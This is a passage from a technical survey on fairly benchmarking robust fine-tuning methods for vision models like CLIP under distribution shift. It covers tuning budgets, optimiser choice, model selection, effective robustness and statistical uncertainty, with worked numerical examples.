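|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 65.5 (DRO) |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 61.1 (C-DANN) |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 68.2 (DANN) |

Under every selection rule, the best specialised method was less than one point ahead of ERM, and several were behind it. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and add that some of the specialised methods might also improve with the same treatment. The study therefore suggests that much of these methods' earlier advantage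 came from weak baselines, though it does not show that the methods are useless.

The selection rule could even reverse the ranking of two methods. In Colored MNIST, one of the digit datasets, the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. When models were selected on validation images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% on this dataset and ERM 52.0%. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. This dataset put IRM slightly ahead of ERM in the oracle averages, although IRM was about 1.8 points behind on the other six.

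Later results for CLIP are more favourable to specialised methods. In *AutoFT*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tuned several methods on ID validation data and tested them on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A, -Sketch and ObjectNet. Plain fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 averaged 54.9%, L2-SP 57.8%, FLYP 60.2% and LP-FT 60.3%. On iWildCam, however, the same four methods scored between 34.7 and 35.6, almost as close together as in DomainBed. This is probably because zero-shot CLIP scores only 11.0 there, so fine-tuning has little robustness to preserve.

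### How the optimiser can decide which method wins

An optimiser uses gradients to update the weights. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) multiplies all gradients by the same learning rate. AdamW also divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with consistently large gradients change less than under SGD.

In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared SGD with AdamW on seven backbones and five tasks, including FMoW, DomainNet and tumour detection. They tried six learning rates for each optimiser and chose the rate and the checkpoint on in-distribution validation data. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, switching from SGD to AdamW raised mean in-distribution accuracy from 90.0% to 92.1% and mean out-of-distribution accuracy much more, from 67.9% to 76.0%.

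Kumar and colleagues traced the gap to the network's first layer, which turns image patches into vectors. In the vision transformers and the ConvNeXt, this layer's gradients were much larger than those of the other layers, so SGD changed it too much. Freezing this layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, raised SGD's OOD mean for ViT-B/16 to 75.9% but did not help AdamW. The cause seems to be a mismatch between the optimisers used for pre-training and fine-tuning. When the researchers pre-trained the same ResNet with each optimiser, only the AdamW version had unusually large gradients in the first layer.

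The optimiser also changed how useful LP-FT appeared. The table gives mean OOD accuracy for ViT-B/16 over the five tasks.

| Optimiser | Plain fine-tuning | LP-FT | LP-FT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 67.9 | 75.0 | +7.1 |
| AdamW | 76.0 | 75.7 | −0.3 |
| SGD with the first layer frozen | 75.9 | 77.5 | +1.6 |

LP-FT shows a large gain over plain fine-tuning with SGD but none with AdamW, so the conclusion of a paper that used only one optimizer would depend on which it chose. Part of the SGD gain comes from DomainNet, where plain fine-tuning was so unstable that the 90% confidence interval extended 18 points either side of the mean. Without DomainNet, LP-FT still leads by 4.9 points with SGD and trails by 0.7 points with AdamW.

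Comparisons of backbones have the same problem. With SGD, CLIP's ViT-L/14 had an OOD mean of 66.8%, below both the smaller ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 at 73.1%. With AdamW, it reached 82.2%, the best of the seven backbones. The optimiser made almost no difference for a ResNet-101. A study should therefore try more than one optimiser on at least part of its grid.

### A procedure for equal tuning

The following procedure treats plain fine-tuning as one of the competing methods, with the same search budget as the others.

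1. Fix the checkpoint, head, image preprocessing, augmentation, batch size and maximum training length for all methods.
2. Choose the optimisers and a range of learning rates for each. Kumar and colleagues used 0.00003 to 0.01 for SGD and 0.0000003 to 0.0001 for AdamW. The range should be wide enough for every method. For LP-FT they divided all the rates by ten, because a model with a trained head needs smaller steps.
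3. Add each method's strength setting to its search, such as λ for L2-SP or κ for FTP. For a penalty, the range should run from almost no effect to almost no change in the model, usually on a logarithmic scale.
4. Draw the same number of settings for each method, for example 20. Plain fine-tuning has no strength setting, so its 20 trials cover the learning rate, weight decay and training length more densely.
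5. If the best value is at the edge of its range, extend the range for all methods that share the setting.
6. Choose one setting and one checkpoint per method by a rule written down in advance, without looking at the test sets.
7. Retrain the chosen setting with new random seeds, test it, and publish the results of all trials, including the failed ones.

Chopra and colleagues gave all their baselines the same optimisation schedule for fairness, but a schedule that suits one method may not suit another, so a shared schedule does not replace this search. The strength setting λ makes the problem worse, because a learning rate that works well at λ = 0.001 may work poorly at λ = 1.

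The hyperparameter searches also have to be comparable in size. In the ImageNet experiments by Choi and colleagues, the search for the baselines covered three learning rates and two weight decays, or six combinations. The search for L2-SP added four values of λ, so a full grid would contain 24 combinations. Part of L2-SP's advantage over plain fine-tuning could therefore come from the larger search.

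### Equal trials or equal compute

The same number of trials can take much longer with one method than with another. By the timings of Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, twenty runs of ten passes each through ImageNet would take about 53 hours with plain fine-tuning and 97 with CaRot. In 53 hours, CaRot could complete 11 runs instead of 20. With the 1-point spread in the example at the start of this section, that would lower its expected best score by about 0.3 points.

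Other methods make it hard to define a trial. WiSE-FT can test ten values of α after a single training run, while a model soup may need dozens of runs to produce one model. Choi and colleagues' AutoFT is an extreme case. It searches for a loss function by adjusting the coefficients of nine terms, including cross-entropy, FLYP's contrastive loss and the L2 distance from the pre-trained weights. It also searches over the learning rate, weight decay and random seed.

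On ImageNet, AutoFT had 500 trials and plain fine-tuning had 6. But each AutoFT trial lasted only 100 training steps. With batches of 512 images, the 500 trials together amount to about 20 passes through ImageNet, whereas six full runs of ten passes each would amount to 60. AutoFT therefore had far more trials but probably less compute for its search. (Choi and colleagues put the extra cost at no more than 5% of one ordinary run on most benchmarks. Twenty passes would be about 200% of a ten-pass run, so ImageNet must be an exception.)

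Giving every method the same number of trials and the same compute does not guarantee that they are tuned equally well. Choi and colleagues ran AutoFT on iWildCam with four search algorithms and the same budget. The best algorithm, which uses earlier trials to choose new settings, reached an OOD score of 38.3. Random search reached 24.5, more than 10 points below plain fine-tuning. Twenty random trials may be enough to tune a method with two settings but far too few if it has twelve.

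Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is a reasonable default when the methods have a similar number of settings and similar running times. Otherwise, a graph of the best validation score against the compute spent is more informative, since it shows whether a slower method eventually overtakes a faster one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses a budget based on compute.

### Choosing a checkpoint or strength

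#### In-distribution validation data

The most common validation set is a held-out part of the fine-tuning data, which a user has even when the future shift is unknown. But selecting by ID accuracy alone can reject a stronger penalty that would lower ID accuracy slightly and raise OOD accuracy a lot. On iWildCam, Choi and colleagues picked α for WiSE-FT by ID validation accuracy. Their results with and without interpolation are identical, which suggests that the selected α left the fine-tuned model unchanged.

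Setting a tolerance in advance can reduce this bias. For example, one could choose the strongest penalty whose ID validation accuracy is within 1 point of the best. The tolerance has to be the same for all methods. A fixed value such as α = 0.5 is also legitimate if nobody chose it by looking at the same test sets.

Researchers who choose settings by balancing several scores on ID validation data need to report how they weighed those scores. Chopra and colleagues chose GRACE's settings this way. In their tests on ViT-B/32, training with an attack strength of 1/255 gave 75.1% on ImageNet, but they adopted 4/255, which gave 74.2% and better accuracy on attacked images. A higher maximum rank for the weight perturbations would have raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images further, from 25.4% to 26.8%, but they did not adopt it. Presumably they settled on some trade-off between the two scores,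 and another group would need to know it to tune a competing method in the same way.

#### A held-out shift

Tuning on validation data from a different shift can select for robustness directly. For camera traps, WILDS provides one set of new cameras for tuning and another for testing. But the validation shift has to resemble the test shift in the right respects. ImageNet-V2 would be a poor validation set for sketches, because plain fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet-V2 while lowering it on ImageNet-R. The two sets also mustn't share images, which rules out tuning on ImageNet-Sketch and testing on all of ImageNet-R.

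In DomainBed, selecting models by leaving out each training domain in turn worked worse than selecting them on ordinary validation data from the training domains, so a held-out shift is not always a better guide than ID data. ERM's mean accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.8%. Most of that drop came from Colored MNIST, but ERM also lost about 0.8 points on average on the other six datasets.

#### Oracle selection

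Oracle selection chooses models using data from the test distribution. In DomainBed it raised ERM's mean accuracy by 1.9 points over ordinary validation, so a method with oracle selection could beat an identical method without it by about that much. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat it as a diagnostic of how much selection could improve, not as a valid way to benchmark. They limited it to 20 test evaluations per method, one per hyperparameter setting, and always used the last checkpoint. Papers that report oracle results should label them as such and give the baselines the same access to test data.

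Some of the gain from selecting on the test images is luck. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good models would appear about 1.1 points better than it is. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours the method with more checkpoints to choose from.

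### What information a method may use

AutoFT shows how much the choice of validation data can matter. For each task, Choi and colleagues gave it up to 1,000 labelled images from a shift that they did not use for testing. AutoFT used these images to choose the loss and other settings, not to train the model. The baselines used ID validation data. The table gives macro F1 scores for ViT-B/16 on iWildCam, without weight interpolation.

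| Method | Validation data | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | ID | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| FLYP | ID | 52.2 | 35.6 |
| AutoFT | ID | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| AutoFT | Shifted | 51.0 | 38.3 |

With the same kind of validation data, AutoFT was only 0.2 points ahead of FLYP. The shifted images added 2.5 points. Most of AutoFT's advantage therefore came from information the baselines did not have, although a method with fewer settings might have made less use of it.

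Using such images is legitimate, since someone who installs cameras at new sites can often label a few hundred pictures first. But a fair comparison would use the same 1,000 images to choose the settings for plain fine-tuning, L2-SP and FLYP. It would also include a baseline that adds these images to the training set, since a practitioner who had labelled them would probably want to train on them. If that baseline did as well as AutoFT, the elaborate search would be hard to justify.

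The benefit of shifted validation data also varies between tasks. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on two newly collected versions of it, AutoFT reached 95.1% with ordinary CIFAR-10 validation images and between 94.5% and 95.5% with four shifted validation sets. They used only 100 validation images, so a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is far too large to separate similar settings. On iWildCam, increasing the number of validation images from 200 to 1,000 raised the OOD score from 37.2 to 38.3, and larger sets did not improve it further.

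For ImageNet, the validation images came from ImageNet-C, whose shifts are synthetic. AutoFT averaged 61.5% over the five test sets, 1.2 points more than LP-FT, but almost all of that lead came from ObjectNet. On the other four sets, AutoFT averaged 61.0% and LP-FT 60.9%.

### One method's numbers in different papers

A comparison that copies baseline results from earlier papers has no control over how those baselines were tuned or how their models were selected. The table below lists published results for CLIP's ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The last column is the mean result across the four distribution shifts.

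| Method | Reported by | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 64.4 |
| WiSE-FT | Choi and colleagues | 82.5 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 61.9 |
| WiSE-FT | Chopra and colleagues | 82.5 | 73.1 | 75.1 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 61.9 |
| FLYP | Morelli and colleagues | 82.6 | 72.7 | 71.4 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 60.6 |
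| FLYP | Choi and colleagues | 82.6 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 60.5 |
| FLYP | Chopra and colleagues | 82.6 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 60.5 |
| AutoFT with interpolation | Choi and colleagues | 82.4 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| SAE-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 64.6 |

The papers list the test sets in different orders. After ImageNet, Morelli and colleagues list ImageNet-R, while Chopra and colleagues list ImageNet-V2. A reader who took the first OOD column in each paper to be the same test set would think the WiSE-FT results differ by 5.6 points, but on ImageNet-V2 they differ by only 0.3. The backbone needs checking too, because the main GRACE results use ViT-B/32.

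The results for WiSE-FT still differ by about 2.5 points on average and by up to 4.6 on ImageNet-A. The interpolation weight α is a likely cause. Morelli and colleagues took their row from the original paper by Wortsman and colleagues, who recommend α = 0.5. Choi and colleagues tried ten values of α and chose the one with the best ID validation accuracy. Chopra and colleagues don't report their value. The row with the highest OOD mean also has the lowest ImageNet accuracy, as one would expect if its α put more weight on the zero-shot model.

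This disagreement is more than ten times SAE-FT's 0.2-point lead over WiSE-FT. If Morelli and colleagues had copied WiSE-FT's results from Choi and colleagues instead, SAE-FT's lead would have been 2.7 points. Whether AutoFT beats WiSE-FT also depends on which WiSE-FT results are used. With interpolation, AutoFT is 2.0 points ahead of the WiSE-FT results in the AutoFT paper but 0.5 points behind those from Wortsman and colleagues.

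The close agreement on FLYP is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the three rows are identical to the last digit on all five test sets, so they probably come from the same training runs. Morelli and colleagues took the third from *StarFT*, along with their results for plain fine-tuning, CAR-FT, CaRot and StarFT.

On iWildCam, copied rows produce an implausible result. Morelli and colleagues list scores of 44.8 in distribution and 33.1 out of distribution for WiSE-FT at its best α, but 47.2 and 35.6 for plain fine-tuning. WiSE-FT with α = 1 is the fine-tuned model, so the best α should do at least as well as that model on whichever score was used to choose α. The two rows are almost certainly based on different fine-tuned models.

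Published averages can also contain errors. For L2-SP with interpolation, Choi and colleagues' summary table gives an OOD mean of 58.9% on the ImageNet shifts, but the five scores in their detailed table average 61.4%. The lower figure matches the ObjectNet score, so it was probably copied by mistake. That figure makes L2-SP look 2.4 points worse than plain fine-tuning with interpolation, when the two are level.

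Comparisons within one laboratory avoid most of these problems. Morelli and colleagues also tested three simpler penalties on changes in the image features. SAE-FT averaged 64.6% on the four shifts and these penalties averaged 64.3% to 64.5%, a difference that Morelli and colleagues call marginal. The copied results for plain fine-tuning, FLYP and CAR-FT are 2.1 to 5.5 points below SAE-FT, but some of that gap may reflect differences in training and tuning between laboratories. A group can find out how much by rerunning one of the copied baselines in its own code. If its result for FLYP differed from the published one by 2 points, a 1-point lead over the other copied rows would be weak evidence of a better method.

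## Scoring the methods: matched accuracy, averages and uncertainty

After tuning, each model has one ID accuracy and several OOD accuracies. Picking the method with the highest mean OOD accuracy is risky, because a method can score well there while hardly learning the task. Wortsman and colleagues tested a CLIP ViT-L/14 before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The zero-shot model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on five shifted test sets. After plain fine-tuning, it scored 86.2% and 68.6%. A method with a learning rate close to zero would leave the zero-shot model almost unchanged, and so would beat plain fine-tuning by about 4.8 points on the shifted test sets.

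### Comparing curves at equal ID accuracy

It is safer to run each method at several strengths and plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, joining the points in order of strength. Depending on the method, one can vary λ, α, the learning rate or the training time. Suppose two methods give these results:

| Strength | Method A, ID | Method A, OOD | Method B, ID | Method B, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
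| Weak | 82 | 55 | 83 | 57 |
| Medium | 80 | 60 | 81 | 62 |
| Strong | 78 | 62 | 79 | 64 |

B's OOD accuracy is 3 to 4.5 points higher than A's at every ID accuracy that both curves cover. At an ID accuracy of 80%, for example, A reaches 60% and B, halfway between its medium and strong settings, reaches 63%. But if a paper reported only A's strong setting and B's weak one, A would look 5 points more robust.

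Reading values off a straight line between two points is legitimate because one can always build a classifier that lies on it. Wortsman and colleagues point out that using one model for a random share of the images and the other for the rest gives the weighted average of their accuracies. With the ViT-L/14 above, choosing between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models by coin toss for each image would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets. A method that reaches 81.4% on ImageNet should therefore reach at least 71.0% on the shifted sets, since choosing at random between the two models already does.

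If two curves cross, the better method depends on how much ID accuracy the user will give up. The study should fix the ID accuracy for the comparison in advance, for example at 1 point below plain fine-tuning on the same backbone. It should also not plot only the upper edge of a cloud of runs, because doing so is a form of oracle selection and the edge rises with the number of runs.

Models with similar ID accuracy can differ widely in OOD accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten epochs with learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.00003, ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. None of the ordinary settings they varied, including the strength of an L2-SP penalty, matched the best points on the WiSE-FT curve. Only an exponential moving average of the weights over training, which is another form of weight averaging,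 reached the curve. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) plots similar curves for LoRA and three methods that train a masked subset of the weights. As the share of trainable weights rose from 1% to 10%, all four methods gained ID accuracy and lost OOD accuracy, with LoRA losing the least. Comparing the methods at a single share would not have shown this difference in sensitivity.

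Training time can also serve as the strength setting. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) plots language-model checkpoints this way, but its OOD axis is accuracy on a different task, so the curves show transfer between tasks rather than robustness on one task. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) followed image models epoch by epoch. Effective robustness peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then shrank, even while ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising. On ImageNet-V2 it shrank to zero. A method that merely learns slowly will therefore look more robust than a fast one after the same number of epochs.

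Such curves should be drawn separately for each run before any averaging. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten tumour-detection networks, pre-trained with different seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. In nearly every network, the settings with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten epochs, this trade-off disappeared from the plot because the networks differed so much.

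### An effective-robustness calculation

Two methods sometimes have no ID accuracy in common. Effective robustness, which subtracts the OOD accuracy expected from a model's ID accuracy, is one way to compare them. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, Andreassen and colleagues fitted this line to a set of reference models:

logit(expected V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896.

The zero-shot ViT-L/14 scores 76.6% on ImageNet, which is a logit of ln(0.766/0.234) = 1.186. The line predicts a logit of 0.9225 × 1.186 − 0.4896 = 0.604 on ImageNet-V2, which is an accuracy of 1/(1 + e^−0.604) = 64.7%. The model actually scored 70.5%, so its effective robustness is +5.8 points. The table applies the same calculation to other results from Wortsman and colleagues.

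| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | Expected on V2 | Actual on V2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 64.7 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| Linear probing | 85.2 | 75.5 | 75.8 | +0.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.9 | 76.8 | −0.1 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 77.7 | 79.5 | +1.8 |

Plain fine-tuning raised ImageNet-V2 accuracy by 6.3 points, but only to the level of an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. WiSE-FT scored 2.7 points higher than plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-V2. About 0.8 of those points follow from its higher ImageNet accuracy, and the other 1.9 are a gain in robustness.

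The zero-shot model has the highest effective robustness and the lowest accuracy on both test sets, so this measure should not be used alone to rank methods. Its bias toward methods that learn little is even stronger on ImageNet-R, because weaker fine-tuning of CLIP usually leaves accuracy there higher and also lowers the expected accuracy. When two methods have equal ID accuracy, their expected accuracy is the same and cancels out. Methods on one backbone can therefore be compared without calculating effective robustness if their curves overlap.

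### Where the reference line misleads

The expected accuracy depends on the reference models' training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr images. On ImageNet-V2, the YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test used held-out YFCC images. In both cases, the ID test came from the other group's data, so the group that looked more robust had low ID accuracy for its general ability.

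Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, one for each training source:

logit(β) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b.

For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture, this raised the R² of the fit on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982. The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 5.96 points to zero, and the YFCC models' average fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

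After accounting for all the models' ID accuracies, Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers. The held-out LAION images probably include drawings, so adjusting for accuracy on them hides part of the LAION models' advantage on drawings, which a user would still care about. The adjustment also requires known training data, which rules out OpenAI's CLIP. Shi and colleagues were unsure how to apply it to WiSE-FT, because an averaged model has no clear "training distribution".

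Some shifts have no usable line. Miller and colleagues could not obtain one for tumour detection even by averaging each model over ten training runs. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet models on satellite images in which they had linked the label to the region and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted the corrupted labels perfectly, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive among models with stronger regularisation, earlier stopping or narrower layers. A robust fine-tuning method that keeps a model from memorising wrong labels could therefore follow a different line from the reference models.

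In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a close linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy is a reason to doubt the benchmark. If models relied on cues that hold only in the training data, such as a background that goes with one class, and the shift broke those cues, higher ID accuracy should not reliably bring higher OOD accuracy. If they are right, effective robustness is easiest to compute on benchmarks that do not test for this kind of failure. A study that uses effective robustness should plot the reference models, report the R² of the line, and use the curves instead if the fit is poor.

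### Averaging over test sets

The next table gives changes from the zero-shot ViT-L/14, in percentage points, calculated from the results of Wortsman and colleagues.

| Method | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | +5.3 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | +6.3 | −9.2 | −3.0 | −5.8 | −12.3 | −4.8 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | +9.0 | +0.4 | +3.8 | +2.0 | +2.2 | +3.5 |

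Plain fine-tuning raises mean OOD accuracy by about 1.7 points over ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch alone, but lowers it over all five sets. ImageNet-V2 is a near shift, close to the fine-tuning data, and the other four are further away. Separate means for near and far shifts, a division FRAMES-VQA also uses, would show both effects. WiSE-FT beats zero-shot CLIP on every set, so its advantage does not depend on how the sets are averaged.

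Accuracy on even a single test set is an average over different kinds of image. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched OOD test sets for subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. In a set of camera-trap photographs, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 images (16% of the set). That subset contained partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while the rest typically showed centred animals in daylight. In a set of chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the images.

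A search like this could find such subsets by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models they had kept out of the search. Random subsets still showed a strong positive correlation. The size of the problem varies, and in PACS they found a clearly negative correlation in only 6% of the images. A practical check when comparing fine-tuning methods is to split each test set by whatever the dataset records, such as camera or time of day, and see whether a method's gain has the same sign in every part.

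The mean is a sensible headline figure if the test sets resemble the mix of conditions in which the model will be used. If nobody knows which shift to expect and a failure would be serious, the result on the worst shift matters more. The worst change in accuracy is a better figure to report than the lowest accuracy, which mostly reflects which test set is hardest. For plain fine-tuning above, the lowest accuracy is 57.9% on ImageNet-Sketch, but the largest drop is on ImageNet-A. The minimum is also noisier than the mean, especially if one of the test sets is small.

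Ranks are useful when the scores have different units, such as accuracy on ImageNet-R and macro F1 on iWildCam, but they don't reflect the size of a difference. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.1 points on three test sets and loses by 6 on a fourth. A has the better average rank, 1.25 against 1.75, but B is 1.4 points more accurate on average, and most users would choose it.

### Seeds, images and datasets

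A difference between two methods can come from chance in training or in the choice of test images or datasets. Retraining with new seeds measures only the first. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, retrained models on five tasks 200 times for each source of variation. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as repeating the hyperparameter search. The total variation was similar in size to typical published improvements. They recommend varying as many of these sources as possible at once, instead of only the initial weights.

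The uncertainty from a limited number of test images is easy to calculate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models item by item, because models tend to get the same items wrong. The paper is about language models, but its formulas are general. On ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 images, two models might each get about half right. If only model A is right on 800 images and only model B is right on 700, A leads by 100/7,500 = 1.3 percentage points.

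Treating the two accuracies as unrelated gives the difference a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/7,500), or 0.82 points, and a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +2.9. The paired calculation uses only the 1,500 images on which one model was right and the other wrong. Its standard error is about √1,500/7,500, or 0.52 points, and its interval runs from +0.3 to +2.3. The second interval excludes zero, so the same predictions now favour A. Others cannot run this paired test from published accuracies alone, so it is worth releasing the predictions for each image.

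These formulas assume that images are independent, but pictures from one camera share a background and lighting, and iWildCam's OOD test set comes from only 48 cameras. In Miller's data, allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error up to three times as large. If all the test images come from one hospital, adding more of them can't show how results vary between hospitals.

Runs can also be paired by giving both methods the same seed, data order and starting head. Suppose A's lead over B in five such pairs is 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.8 points. The mean is 0.6 and the standard error 0.25. With only five pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side, from −0.1 to +1.3. This includes zero, so the result is promising but not conclusive. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest also asking how often A beats B in a single run, which here is four times out of five.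 Ten methods give 45 pairs of methods to compare, and if all ten were equally good, about two of those pairs would still differ "significantly" at the 5% level.

Adding seeds soon stops helping. Suppose A's true lead over B varies between fine-tuning tasks with a standard deviation of 2 points, while seeds and test images each add noise of 0.5 points to the lead measured on one task. With four tasks and three seeds per task, the standard error of the mean lead is

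√(2²/4 + 0.5²/4 + 0.5²/12) = 1.04 points.

Thirty seeds per task would lower this only to 1.03, but eight tasks with three seeds each would lower it to 0.74. The five ImageNet shifts do not count as five tasks here, because they all test the same fine-tuned models.

### Separating method, backbone and interaction

For a grid of methods and backbones, one can write the score of a run as

y = overall mean + method effect + backbone effect + interaction + error.

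The score y could be the mean OOD accuracy at an ID accuracy matched separately for each backbone. A method's effect is its average score minus the overall mean, and a backbone's effect is defined the same way. The interaction is what remains of the mean score in a cell of the grid after subtracting the overall mean and both effects, and the error is the variation between repeated runs in that cell.

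| OOD accuracy | Small backbone | Large backbone | Method mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 56 | 66 | 61 |
| Method Q | 53 | 71 | 62 |
| Backbone mean | 54.5 | 68.5 | 61.5 |

In this invented example, the method effects are −0.5 for P and +0.5 for Q, and the backbone effects are −7 for the small backbone and +7 for the large one. The predicted score for P on the small backbone is the overall mean plus the two effects, or 61.5 − 0.5 − 7 = 54. The actual score is 56, so the interaction is +2. For Q on the small backbone it is −2, and on the large backbone it is −2 for P and +2 for Q.

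Q beats P by 1 point on average, but it loses by 3 on the small backbone and wins by 5 on the large one. A user who can run only the small backbone and follows the overall ranking would choose the wrong method. The overall ranking also depends on which backbones the organisers included. If they added a second small backbone with the same results as the first, P would lead on average by 0.3 points. When the winner depends on the backbone, a study should publish a ranking for each backbone.

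Shares of variance can mislead in a similar way. In the example, the backbone accounts for 92% of the variation between the four cells, the interaction for 7.5% and the method for 0.5%. The choice of method still matters, because it makes a difference of 3 or 5 points, depending on the backbone. The backbone's share also depends partly on which backbones the organisers choose, and it grows if those backbones differ more in size.

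One run per cell isn't enough to separate the interaction from random error, so each cell needs at least two. Interactions are also harder to measure than method effects. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point and each cell has three runs, the standard error is 0.58 points for Q's average lead over P and 1.15 points for the difference between its leads on the two backbones. That difference is 8 points here, but a difference of 1 or 2 points would be hard to detect.

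Shi and colleagues report a real grid of this kind. They pre-trained CLIP models on 15 million images from either YFCC or LAION, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and then applied WiSE-FT. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifts, in points.

| ID tests used for the prediction | Pre-training data | Plain fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | WiSE-FT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | YFCC | −0.99 | 3.30 | 4.29 |
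| ImageNet only | LAION | −1.29 | 8.29 | 9.58 |
| ImageNet and pre-training source | YFCC | −0.25 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| ImageNet and pre-training source | LAION | 2.01 | 4.68 | 2.67 |

WiSE-FT scores higher in every row, so the interaction does not affect the ranking of these two methods, but the size of the interaction depends heavily on the score. WiSE-FT's lead is 5.3 points larger for LAION than for YFCC when ImageNet is the only ID test, but only 0.8 points larger when both ID tests are used. That 0.8-point difference is smaller than the typical spread between models in the same group.

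## How much the method matters compared with the size of the model

For CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a larger backbone usually raises OOD accuracy more than a better fine-tuning method. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 adds about 11 or 12 points if both models use a good robust method. Replacing plain fine-tuning with the best robust method adds about 5 to 8 points on ViT-B/16. The same replacement adds between 7 and 11.5 points on ViT-L/14, which can match the gain from the larger backbone.

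Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, who developed TRACER, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with three seeds per method and tested it on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A, -Sketch and ObjectNet. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 58.4% on these five sets, FLYP 59.5%, LP-FT 59.9%, CaRot 62.5% and TRACER 64.1%. The standard deviation of these averages across seeds was at most 0.2 points, so random variation between training runs does not explain TRACER's lead.

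### Results at each size

Each of the next three tables uses the results of one paper. The figures are mean accuracies (%) over ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch, the four shifts that all three papers report. The right-hand columns show the gain from a larger backbone with the method fixed, and the bottom row shows the gain from the method with the backbone fixed. The first table uses results from Asadollahzadeh and colleagues.

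| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | B/16 to L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 43.1 | 59.5 | 72.0 | +12.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.9 | 57.1 | 65.2 | +8.1 |
| LP-FT | 41.5 | 59.4 | 67.4 | +8.0 |
| FLYP | 42.7 | 60.6 | 72.8 | +12.2 |
| CaRot | 42.7 | 64.0 | 75.6 | +11.6 |
| TRACER | 42.7 | 65.5 | 76.7 | +11.2 |
| TRACER minus plain | +0.8 | +8.4 | +11.5 | |

(The paper has two results for LP-FT on ViT-B/16, which average 61.3% and 59.4% on these four sets. The table uses the second, which the paper lists beside plain fine-tuning.)

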